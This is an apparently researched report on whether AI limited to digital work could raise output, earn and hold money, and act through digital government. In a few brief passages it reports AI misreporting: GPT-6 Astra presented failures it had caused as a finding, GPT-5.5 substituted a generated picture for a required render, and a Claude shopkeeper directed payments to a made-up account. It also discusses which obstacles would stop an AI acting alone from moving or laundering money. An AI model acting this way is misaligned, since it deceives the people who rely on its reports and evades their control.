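Y = A[αR^ρ + (1−α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

*Y* is output, *R* is the amount of remote work, *N* is the amount of all other work, and *A* is the general level of technology. α sets the weight of remote work. Epoch AI uses α = 0.34, its estimate of the share of tasks that are remote. We measure *Y*, *R*, *N* and *A* relative to today, so each starts at 1.

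At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the function simplifies to

Y = 1 / (0.34/R + 0.66/N)

As *R* grows, the term 0.34/R shrinks towards zero. If *N* stays at 1, output cannot exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times today's level, however many AI systems do remote work. Ten times as much remote work raises output by 44 percent, and a hundred times as much raises it by only 51 percent.

The ceiling rises if people who lose remote jobs take up physical ones. Suppose 34 of every 100 workers do remote work and half of them move to physical jobs. The number in other work rises from 66 to 83, so *N* becomes 83/66, or 1.26, and the ceiling becomes 1.26/0.66, or about 1.9. This is the doubling of US GDP that Epoch AI reports as its pessimistic case.

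The same calculation for other elasticities gives very different results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output if remote work rises 100 times | The same, if half the displaced workers also move | Ceiling if remote work grows without limit and nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 5.6 | None |
| 2 | 16 | 17 | None |
| 4 | 26 | 26 | None |
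| 10 | 31 | 31 | None |

Epoch AI describes its optimistic case, σ = 10, as growth by a factor of more than ten. It considers this case more likely than the pessimistic one and thinks a tenfold expansion is probable.

The elasticity also determines how income would be divided between remote work and other work. If each kind of work earned what it added at the margin, remote work would earn 34 percent of income today. After a hundredfold increase in remote work, its share would be about 97 percent at σ = 10. At σ = 0.5, remote work would become so cheap that its share would fall to about 0.5 percent, and people would spend mostly on work that can't be done remotely.

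α is also uncertain, though it matters much less than σ. Epoch AI treats every task as equally valuable, but jobs that people can do from home account for 46 percent of US wages. With α = 0.46, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from about 1.5 to 1.9, even if no one changes jobs.

Moving workers into physical jobs may add less than the example implies. The function leaves out vans, tools and buildings, and without more of these, 26 percent more workers would not do 26 percent more physical work. Workers would also need time to retrain, for example from accountant to electrician.

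### Does 2020 show a high elasticity?

Epoch AI's main evidence for a high elasticity is that US output fell only mildly in 2020, when about a third of workers switched to working from home. It argues that output would have fallen much more if remote and other work were hard to substitute for each other. Fitting the function to US data since 2008 gave an elasticity of 12.9, which Epoch AI says readers should take with "a huge grain of salt".

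The calculation treats a person who starts working at home as a loss of one kind of labour and a gain of another. If 5 workers in 100 were remote before the pandemic and 35 were afterwards, remote work rose sevenfold and other work fell by about a third. With α set at 0.05 to match the share before the pandemic, output would drop by 28 percent if the elasticity σ were 0.5, and would not drop if it were very high. Output fell by only about 9 percent, so a high elasticity fits better.

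An accountant who started working from home in 2020 only changed where she worked. If *R* means work that people can do remotely, as it does when Epoch AI sets α at 34 percent, then her move changed neither *R* nor *N*, and we would expect a mild fall in output at any elasticity.

Physical work fell too little in 2020 to reveal much, although the people who stopped working would otherwise provide a better test, because most of them did jobs that need a body. If *N* falls by 10 percent and *R* stays the same, output falls by 6.8 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 6.6 percent at σ = 10. For small changes, the loss depends almost entirely on the missing work's share of the economy. The elasticity makes a large difference only when one kind of work grows or shrinks several times over. The US government was also supporting incomes and spending in 2020, which would hide a difference this small.

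Davis, Ghent and Gregory (2021), in *The Work-from-Home Technology Boon and Its Consequences*, estimate that the elasticity of substitution between working at home and working in the office, a measure of how easily one replaces the other, is about 5. This estimate describes how an employer might divide the same person's week between the two places, so it has the same limitation as the pandemic evidence.

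Epoch AI acknowledges that output may instead have held up because people could always do much of this work at home. It replies that the distinction hardly matters, because if more work can be done remotely, AI could take over more of it, so the effects would be large either way.

That reply is right about the direction but not the size. At σ = 0.5, raising the remote share from 34 to 60 percent raises the ceiling on output from 1.5 to 2.5 times its current level. A tenfold increase would require 90 percent of work to be remote. Still, even the lower ceiling allows a large gain. If this effect alone raised output by half over ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points to annual growth, roughly twice the usual growth rate of rich economies.

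### Skilled and unskilled workers as a proxy

Epoch AI's other evidence comes from labour economists, who have long studied how easily employers can replace workers without a college education with graduates, and the reverse. It cites a review of 72 studies containing 682 estimates of this elasticity of substitution, which is higher when replacement is easier. Most were between 1 and 3, but the reviewers found that journals had favoured low estimates and that the true value was probably closer to 4.

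Two reviews by Havranek, Irsova and colleagues give very different estimates of this elasticity. The published review, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2022), gives a mean of 4 and a lower bound of 2, with smaller values in developing countries. An earlier working paper, *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, used 729 estimates from 76 studies and put the elasticity in the United States between 0.6 and 0.9. In the production function above, a hundredfold increase in remote work would multiply output by 16 to 26 using the published figures, and by 1.8 to 3.7 using the earlier ones.

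One difficulty is that researchers usually estimate the inverse of the elasticity. An inverse of 0.25 means an elasticity of 4, and an inverse of 1.25 means an elasticity of 0.8. Moderate corrections for bias can therefore move the estimated elasticity from one side of 1 to the other.

Even a precise figure for the elasticity between graduates and other workers would be an imperfect guide to the elasticity between digital and physical work, because the two divisions don't match. Surgeons and nurses are skilled workers whose jobs need a body, while many call-centre staff have no degree and could work from anywhere. More importantly, graduates can do physical work. If a town has too many graduates and too few waiters, some of the graduates can wait tables, which is one reason the two groups can replace each other. An AI confined to digital work can't do this, so the elasticity between its work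 and physical work is probably lower than the one between graduates and other workers.

For its pessimistic case, Epoch AI borrows an elasticity of substitution of about 0.5 from studies of how people choose between food and other goods. It treats this as a floor, reasoning that hardly anything is harder to replace than food. This is a reasonable rough guess, but shoppers' preferences don't show how a builder or a hospital combines different kinds of work, and some estimates of substitution in production are lower.

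### Weak links

Many growth economists think the elasticity between tasks is well below 1. They call the tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. Charles Jones of Stanford illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The shuttle exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold and leaked. Their failure was enough to destroy the shuttle, however well engineers had built the rest of it. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory of development, in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others.

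Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They argued that bottlenecks could limit the effect of automation on growth, although growth could still explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. More recently, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated how strong the limit might be. They ask what would happen if AI did a set of tasks infinitely well and everything else stayed the same. If those tasks now account for a share *s* of GDP, output is multiplied by

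(1 / (1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

This is the same ceiling as in the worked example, with *s* in place of α. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely good software would raise GDP by only about 2 percent. They then suppose that the cognitive work a remote worker could do with a computer accounts for half of labour's two thirds of GDP, or a third of the total. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, infinite automation of that third raises GDP by 18 percent. At σ = 0.75, it multiplies GDP by about 3.4.

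Under the same formula, output depends heavily on the last tasks left to people. If AI and machines did 95 percent of tasks infinitely well, output at σ = 0.3 would be about 3.6 times as high, compared with 1.18 times if they did only the first third that well. Growth would later slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5 percent, such as rewiring an old building or calming a patient with dementia at night.

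One kind of evidence for a low elasticity is research on how easily machines replace workers. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average elasticity was 0.9, but it fell to 0.3 after they corrected for publication bias and weak methods. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because the estimates include cases where firms shift tasks from people to machines. But this evidence compares machines with workers rather than screen work with physical work, so it is also a proxy, and the low average depends on the corrections.

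The other evidence, from computers themselves, is mixed. Computing power has grown enormously and its price has fallen sharply, yet the share of US business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, as expected with an elasticity below 1. However, the digital economy's share of US GDP rose between 2005 and 2021 although its prices fell relative to others, which suggests an elasticity above 1. New products such as smartphones may account for some of that rise, so neither trend settles whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

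Kording and Marinescu's *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025) comes closest to the distinction that matters for an AI without a body, dividing the economy into physical work and "intelligence" work, which people could do virtually. It classifies surgery and classroom teaching as physical, although both need a lot of thought. Better lesson plans help children only up to a point, because a teacher still has to deliver them to a room of pupils. Smarter controls can likewise raise a car factory's output and cut its waste, but the machines can move only so fast.

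They set the elasticity between the two kinds of work below 1, a value borrowed from research on machines and workers in manufacturing, so their results illustrate the argument but don't test it. In their main simulation, wages first rise as AI makes everyone more productive, then fall as displaced people crowd into physical work. More investment in physical equipment would support those wages, because displaced workers need vans and tools. Kording told Penn Today that people will need physical goods as long as they live in the real world.

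Weak links may limit the benefits of AI more than they limit its dangers. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that damage to a single link can do great harm, and that someone could use an AI that was superhuman at programming to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### Can the economy work around physical tasks?

The *physical remainder* is the work that still needs a body on the spot when everything possible is done by computer. The calculations so far hold this remainder fixed, and the main reply to the weak-links view is that it will shrink.

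Some physical work can be eliminated without robots. Video rental once needed shops, shelves and staff, and streaming replaced nearly all of that with software and data centres, because customers had only needed the shop to get a film. Changes like this make remote work a better substitute for physical work over years than over a month. They are also the easiest changes to make, so an elasticity of substitution measured while they are happening may be too high for a hundredfold increase in digital work. People still need roofs, meals and nursing after the video shop and the bank branch have been replaced, so a single constant elasticity can't represent both stages.

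AI could also make physical workers more productive. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a person or a machine does each task, but *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) notes that people often use AI to do a task jointly. An apprentice who gets good advice through an earpiece might repair a boiler that would otherwise wait for an expert. The essay also argues that companies would direct their research at whatever was holding output back, because improvements there would be worth the most. It proposes adding digital workers to the model as a separate kind of labour, but they would help only with tasks that software can do, so they would not raise a limit set by how much work roofers can do.

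People disagree about how fast robots could take over the rest. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that fairly ordinary hardware engineering is now the main constraint on robots, that software is beginning to compensate for their lack of dexterity, and that after 2030 the remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. This is one commentator's forecast, and the slow spread of Lee's delivery robots is a reason to be cautious about it.

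Jones and Tonetti estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but had kept improving their machines on the tasks already automated, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth would have been lost. Growth came mostly from moving machines into new tasks, which is also what it would take to reduce the work that still needs a body. The estimate depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks were automated in each year, a method they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half as high, the measured advantage of machines over workers almost vanishes.

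Their forecasts depend on how quickly automation continues. If AI follows the pattern of past automation, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the existing trend. If every machine improved as fast as computers have, growth would approach 10 percent by 2040. Both forecasts assume σ = 0.3, so the difference comes from the speed of automation.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers the long run of an economy where computers can do all valuable work. He separates *bottleneck* work, without which growth would stall, from *supplementary* work, which can stay at the same level while the economy grows. His examples of bottlenecks include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work might include literature, hospitality, design and customer support. He proves that computers would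 eventually do all the bottleneck work, because an economy that kept expanding some essential tasks while others stayed fixed would waste resources. Output would then grow as fast as computing power.

The proof assumes that computer systems can control machines to do physical work when necessary, so it does not apply to an AI that lacks those machines. Many of his bottlenecks require some physical work, while several of his supplementary examples are work that people already do on a computer. If his lists are roughly right, an AI limited to digital work could take over much of today's work without removing the bottlenecks that limit growth. He gives no date for the end of the transition.

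The supply of digital work has physical limits of its own. Epoch AI estimates that ten billion digital workers running continuously would need the equivalent of about 250 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, which it expects could be possible in the early 2030s. Making those chips, building the data centres and connecting them to power stations would take physical work. In the production function, *R* can rise a hundredfold while *N* stays the same, but in practice some of *N* would have to go into producing *R*.

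## Can money be earned, held and moved entirely online?

Anyone who wants chips, electricity or a driver's time has to pay for them, so money is the most general way for someone at a computer to obtain what physical work produces. An AI confined to software could earn money by selling digital work, but it would also need somewhere to keep the money and a way to pay people. Earning money depends mostly on skill, while keeping and spending it depend more on banks, exchanges and sellers, many of which must identify their customers.

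### How much freelance work can AI systems do?

On freelance websites such as Upwork, a client posts a job, a freelancer delivers files, and the site passes on the payment, and the two may never speak. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from sites like these. Each project includes the client's brief, the files needed for the work, and a professional's finished product, along with the time and price the professional reported. The projects cost $143,991 in total, and the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours.

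Mazeika and colleagues' index leaves out physical work, work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking), and work that needs contact with the client or a team. The agents also never had to find a client, agree on a price or answer a complaint, so the index covers only the production part of freelancing.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments are reliable, because almost all the AI work was failing when the index began, and evaluators who rejected everything would have agreed every time.

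| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

In the first published results, Fable 5, an Anthropic model, completed 16.1 percent of freelance projects. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators could judge only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Even if it had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

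Some of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit is now $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. Agents can work for up to 24 hours with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticises each draft until it approves the work or the budget runs out. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both worked under these conditions, so the doubling between them is better evidence of progress than the sixfold rise since launch.

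Most of the work is still not good enough to sell. In the early tests, 46 percent of failed projects were of poor quality and 36 percent were incomplete. Newer models make subtler mistakes. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked good until evaluators examined the prongs. GPT-5.5 was supposed to render its 3D model of a bathroom, which was malformed, but instead delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator.

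Software can't yet do the evaluators' job either. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3 percent. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could be useful for comparing them. A seller who used it to decide which projects to deliver would send clients a lot of bad work.

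No published score on the index seems to cover the models released since Fable 5. The closest evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65 percent of the criteria for an employee's work, but that all of their work would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either. The tasks come from one research organisation whose staff wrote the criteria, so the results don't translate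 into an automation rate.

### What would an AI earn per project?

Mazeika and colleagues give a mean price of $632.60. If an AI succeeds on 15.8 percent of projects, and the ones it completes are of average value, it earns

0.158 × $632.60 ≈ $100 per attempt

(Dividing the total price by 240 gives a slightly lower mean of $600, and therefore $95 per attempt.) Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on an attempt. The Center for AI Safety set this limit so that most projects would finish without reaching it, and has not reported the average cost. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $100 per project.

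The result also depends on which projects succeed. The table shows the profit or loss per attempt if successful projects are worth the mean price or only the median.

| Average cost per attempt | Successes worth $633 | Successes worth $200 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 profit | $18 loss |
| $100 | About zero | $68 loss |
| $150 | $50 loss | $118 loss |

Some evidence suggests that models' successes aren't confined to small jobs. Their success rates do not fall on projects that took humans longer, which presumably also cost more. But the first successes were mostly in sound effects, logos, reports and data retrieval, and many such jobs are cheap.

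These sums overstate how well the AI does because they leave out the damage its failures would do to its reputation. A freelancer who disappointed five clients out of six would soon stop getting work. Someone could check each project and deliver only the good ones, but they would need the professional software and the skill to use it. If a check cost $30, it would take almost a third of the $100.

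### Would clients keep paying?

An AI that can do a freelancer's job may not be able to charge a freelancer's price, because the client may have access to the same AI. *Digital Freelancers Find More Work and New Pressure on Pay* (PYMNTS, September 2026) reports on a survey of about 2,100 Americans. Of those who had needed digital or creative work, 57.5 percent had used AI to do it themselves, and 19.1 percent had paid someone.

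Small jobs seem to be disappearing fastest. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Upwork's managers told investors AI was hurting demand for contracts of $500 or less. More than half the projects in the Remote Labor Index fall in that range. The article also cites the data company Vollna, which counted more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings had fallen in 11 of 12 categories, including by 32 percent in writing and 20 percent in translation. AI is probably not the only cause, since Upwork has also been moving towards larger clients.

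Where demand is growing, the price of simple work is falling. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13 percent. Total earnings from this work therefore rose by about 65 percent (1.90 × 0.87 = 1.65). Pay for more complex work with AI rose.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, describes larger budgets for AI-related projects. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed budgets for these projects were about 52 percent higher than for other projects in the same line of work and month, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5 percent higher. On hourly contracts, freelancers worked about 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days. A project with both the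 longer hours and the higher rates would cost about 43 percent more, so most of the extra budget may pay for more work. However, the figures come from different samples of contracts and run only to April 2026.

In its own report, Upwork says that freelancers who do AI work earn 34 percent more per hour than others. The gap between this figure and the joint study's 1.5 percent is probably due largely to which jobs use AI. A programmer earns more than a typist whether or not they use AI, and the joint study compares similar jobs. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI creates work for freelancers.

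A good reputation may also be losing some of its value. A study of nearly 50,000 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026, described in UCLA Anderson Review, suggests that clients now treat freelancers as more interchangeable because AI narrows the gap between skilled and less experienced workers. That would make it easier for newcomers without a record to find work, though for lower pay.

The whole market is also fairly small. Clients spent $914 million through Upwork in the third quarter of 2026, or about $3.7 billion a year. An AI that won 15.8 percent of this spending would take in less than $600 million a year before costs, which is small compared with the cost of a large data centre.

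### Shops run by AI agents

Running a business does not require pleasing one client at a time, but AI agents have lost money in most published trials, including Andon Labs' shop and café.

In a smaller test in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and handed out discounts to staff who asked. For a while it told customers to send payment to an account it had made up. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800 in a month. Anthropic later reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped the losses.

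These trials are too small to show whether an agent could run a profitable business, and the early ones used models that are now outdated. A company provided the money in each trial, so the trials test how well an AI manages someone else's funds.

### Who can hold money?

A bank deposit is a debt the bank owes to a customer, so the bank has to know who the customer is. US banks must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number before they open a personal account. A company can have an account, but the bank usually has to identify a person who controls the company and anyone who owns a quarter or more of it. Other rich countries have similar rules. An AI has no legal identity, so it can't own an account, but it can operate one for its owner.

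Software can hold bitcoin in the practical sense that it can store and use a *private key*, a secret number that allows its holder to sign transfers from an address on a *blockchain*. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. These computers check that the signature is valid, but not who made it.

Holding a key gives access to coins but not legal authority over them. If a company's AI agent controls a key, a court would normally treat the coins as the company's property, and any coins the agent stole would still belong to the victim. The agent's access is also not fully secure, because the key has to be stored on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to read or copy the key or switch the machine off. A person can memorise a key or keep it on paper instead, but an AI without a body can't.

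### Which money can someone freeze?

Most digital money depends on an institution that can stop a payment. A bank must freeze an account when a court orders it or when the government sanctions the owner. An *exchange*, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, can also freeze coins it keeps for customers.

*Stablecoins* are digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. They move on blockchains like other cryptocurrencies, but Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze the tokens at any address. Unlike cash, they can therefore be frozen like a bank deposit, even in the holder's own wallet. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens under a lawful order once its rules take effect, in January 2027 at the latest.

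Nobody can freeze bitcoin in this way, because it has no issuer, but investigators can seize it if they get the private key. In 2022 the US Justice Department recovered about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Agents found the keys in files that a suspect had stored online. Exchanges can also refuse coins that they trace to a theft, which makes them harder to sell.

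| Form of money | Who must know the holder | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | The bank | The bank, on its own or under a court order |
| Coins kept at an exchange | The exchange | The exchange, in the same way |
| Stablecoins held by private key | Nobody until redemption or sale | The issuer |
| Bitcoin held by private key | Nobody until sale | Nobody remotely, though police can seize the key |
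| Cash | Usually nobody for small sums | Police, if they find it |

Cash is the hardest form of money to stop remotely, but an AI without a body can't hold it.

### How much money moves through computers?

Measured by value, nearly all money moves online. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, carried about 210 million transfers in 2024, worth roughly $1,130 trillion in total and $5.4 million on average. It moved a sum equal to a year of US GDP every six or seven working days. The total can far exceed GDP because GDP includes only value added, while the same dollar can pass through Fedwire many times, often to settle trades in bonds or currencies.

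The figures below come from the organisations that run each system, except those for cash, which come from a Federal Reserve consumer survey, and those for stablecoins, which come from market trackers. Some measure amounts at one point in time and others over a period, so they can't be added together.

| System | Scale | Who can send a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fedwire | About $4.5 trillion per working day, 2024 | Institutions with an account at the Federal Reserve |
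| CHIPS, a private system for large dollar payments | About $1.8 trillion per working day | Its member banks |
| Visa cards | About $14 trillion worldwide in the year to September 2025 | Cardholders, through shops that accept cards |
| Cash | 14% of US consumer payments by number, 2024 | Anyone who can hand it over |
| Dollar stablecoins | More than $300 billion outstanding in late 2025 | Anyone with the private key |

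Software already sends most of these payments, but under the authority of a bank or a cardholder. Only approved institutions can use the largest systems directly, so a person at home has to ask her bank to send money through Fedwire.

The systems also differ in whether a mistaken payment can be reversed. A Fedwire payment is final once the receiving bank has the money, while a cardholder can dispute a purchase weeks later. No office can reverse a valid blockchain transfer. A careless agent could therefore do more lasting damage with a crypto wallet than with a credit card.

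### Payment standards for AI agents

Payment and technology companies have been writing rules for purchases by AI agents since 2025. Mastercard and Visa each announced a way for shops to recognise an approved agent and link it to a cardholder. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a standard for buying things inside ChatGPT. Google's standard uses signed digital documents, called mandates, to record what the customer has authorised. For example, a customer might allow an agent to buy two concert tickets for up to $200, and the shop can check the signature before it accepts the order.

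Under all these standards, the shop knows who will be responsible if the customer later denies the purchase. The standards are designed for agents that act for a person or a company, so the software can use the customer's authority but has none of its own.

The crypto exchange Coinbase designed the x402 standard for small payments between programs. When a program requests data, the website replies with a price, and the program pays in stablecoins and receives the data. The website only has to check that the payment has arrived. This suits purchases of a few cents, where a card fee would be more than the price of the data. This is the closest arrangement to an AI paying on its own, although the issuer can still freeze the stablecoins and a person has usually funded the wallet.

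The standards overlap, and companies have not settled on one. None of them changes who can legally own the money.

### What did the Bybit theft show?

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft at the time. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea and said the thieves had already converted some of the money into bitcoin and other assets, spread across thousands of addresses on several blockchains.

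But the thieves could not yet spend much of it. The FBI published a list of addresses and asked exchanges and other crypto companies to block transactions connected with them. It expected the thieves to launder the assets further and eventually turn them into ordinary currency. Two months after the attack, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said investigators could still trace about 69 percent of the money, had lost track of 28 percent and had frozen less than 4 percent.

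Those figures are only partly reassuring, because freezing recovered very little and more than a quarter of the money disappeared from view. The thieves had to find people who would exchange the coins for money they could use, while everyone could see where most of the coins were, and this slowed them down. An AI acting alone would lack the agents, companies and foreign brokers that help a state do this, and any coins it stole would be just as visible. It would face fewer obstacles with money it had earned honestly, but an exchange would still want to know whose money it was.

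### Where does money turn into things?

Money in a wallet or an account can buy a physical resource only if someone who has that resource, such as a shopkeeper, landlord, electricity supplier or worker, accepts the payment. If the buyer has cryptocurrency and the seller wants ordinary money, an exchange or a bank also has to agree to convert it. Any of them can refuse, and some have to refuse customers they can't identify.

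Sellers scrutinise buyers more closely as purchases get larger. A shop that sells a box of screws rarely asks who is paying, and Andon Labs' agents bought their stock with little difficulty. A seller of land needs a buyer whom the land registry will recognise. An electricity company that connects a data centre wants a contract, security for payment and a party it can sue. The makers of advanced AI chips must follow US export rules, so they have to ask where the chips are going.

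Computing power is the most important exception for an AI, because customers can rent it online without a physical delivery. An AI could spend its earnings on more computing power without directing any physical work. But cloud companies can close accounts they find suspicious, and large customers have to sign contracts.

Hiring people is the other way to turn digital money into physical results. Small tasks need little more than a payment and a willing worker. *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers* (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026) reports that clients' AI agents have been posting jobs for humans on Upwork. Hayden Brown, the company's chief executive, said the agents were not having much success so far, but she expects demand from them to grow. These agents act for clients who already have accounts, so a person or company can pay the worker if the agent doesn't.

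## How much of government can be conducted through digital systems?

Much of what government officials do is work with information. They register births, assess taxes, grant permits, pay pensions and settle disputes, and they could do nearly all of this at a computer. Police officers, nurses and soldiers, who make up a large part of the public payroll, could not do most of their work this way. Government also depends on authority more than a company does. Governments make and enforce the laws under which banks, land registries and export controls can stop a buyer from turning money into something physical. Nobody has to obey a judgment written by an amateur, even if it is better than the judge's.

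### What do the rankings count?

South Korea came first among 194 countries in the UN's E-Government Survey for 2026, ahead of Denmark and Singapore, according to Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026). The average score rose from 0.638 in 2024 to 0.668 on a scale from 0 to 1. The UN now rates 151 countries as high or very high, up from 138, but 1.95 billion people live in countries that score below the average.

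Each score is the average of three others, which The Korea Times' *S. Korea returns to No. 1 in UN e-government survey after 12 years* (2026) lists as online services, telecommunications infrastructure and human capital. The figures for Latvia, published by the Latvian news site bb.lv, show how they combine:

(0.8648 + 0.9524 + 0.8983) / 3 = 0.9052

Only the first score describes what the government does. Human capital covers literacy, schooling and people's ability to use online services, according to Aquaro, who runs the UN's digital government branch (*Korea's digital government leadership comes with global responsibility*, 2026). A country could therefore raise two of its three scores without changing how any government office works.

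The score for online services is more relevant to the question, and South Korea's is 0.9966. It reflects the availability and quality of the services the UN chose to examine, such as those for childbirth, employment and retirement, not the share of their business with the state that Koreans can do online. Worldwide, only 27.4 percent of the services assessed were fully digital, according to bb.lv, a secondary source. That figure depends heavily on how strictly the UN applied the word "fully".

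Britain came seventh in the same ranking, one place above Estonia. Yet the UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) found that 47 percent of central government services and 45 percent of those in the health service had no digital pathway, while Estonia offered an online option for 99 percent of its services. The review is almost two years older than the ranking, but Britain is unlikely to have closed such a large gap since then. The new GOV.UK app, one of the main reforms, had 316,000 downloads by the end of 2025, according to GDS's *Our roadmap for modern digital government* (2026).

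### The most digital state, and a less digital one

Estonia gives its residents a digital identity, and a signature made with it has the same legal force as a handwritten one. In the parliamentary election of March 2023, slightly more than half of voters cast their ballots online. Divorce was one of the last procedures that required a visit to an office. Couples have been able to apply for it online since December 2024, but they still have to marry in person.

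Estonia's figure of 99 percent of public services online counts each type of service once, so a rarely used permit counts as much as income tax. It covers only services that people request, which excludes police patrols, prisons and roadworks. Relying on one digital identity is also risky. In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 760,000 Estonian identity cards, and the government suspended the cards' certificates until holders updated them.

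Britain's review gives more information than the rankings do about what happens behind a government website. The tax authority takes about 100,000 telephone calls a day, and the environment department still has more than 500 paper forms. The agency that issues driving licences puts over 80 percent of its services online and handles 95 million digital transactions a year, but it also processes 45,000 items of post a day, or about 11 million over 250 working days. That is roughly one item of post for every eight or nine digital transactions.

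Some online services have what the UK government calls a "digital veneer". People can apply online for Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, but caseworkers then retype the details into several separate systems. *Digital Transformation in Government* (2025), a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, describes the 47 percent as services with manual or paper-based steps. They can't also be the services without a digital pathway, because Pension Credit has both manual steps and a digital pathway. If the figure counted every service with manual steps, it should be far above 47 percent, because the review also found that very few services avoid manual processing altogether.

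In November 2025, mystery shoppers for the European Union tried 96 important services on more than 14,000 government websites, according to Capgemini's *eGovernment Benchmark Report 2026* (2026). dnoticias.pt's *Europa tem de acelerar digitalização dos serviços públicos* reports that services for citizens scored 84.6 out of 100 and those for businesses 88.6. More than a third of the websites were on servers ultimately owned outside the EU, so foreign companies may have technical access to them, although the governments never meant to give those companies a role in governing.

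The United States has gone furthest with payments, which were already mostly electronic. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to stop issuing paper cheques for most federal payments by the end of September. The order makes exceptions for people without bank accounts, for some emergencies and for national security. Its stated reasons are fraud and loss, since the Treasury's cheques are 16 times as likely as electronic transfers to go missing, come back undelivered or be altered. Fewer than 1 percent of people on Social Security, the state pension scheme, still received cheques, or roughly half a million people.

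### Parliaments at home

Administration had been moving online for decades before 2020, but lawmaking had hardly moved because parliaments' rules were mostly written for members meeting in person.

Britain's House of Commons had to change its rules before members could take part from home, and only the few MPs present could make the change. On 21 April 2020 they approved a temporary system in which up to 120 members could join by video while about 50 sat in the chamber. MPs voted remotely for the first time on 12 May. The government let the system lapse later that month, and in early June MPs queued through the Palace of Westminster to vote in person. The House then let members who couldn't attend name a proxy, and by early 2021 party managers were casting votes for hundreds of absent colleagues. Proxy voting still required someone to be there, and it gave members at home less control than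 voting from their own computers.

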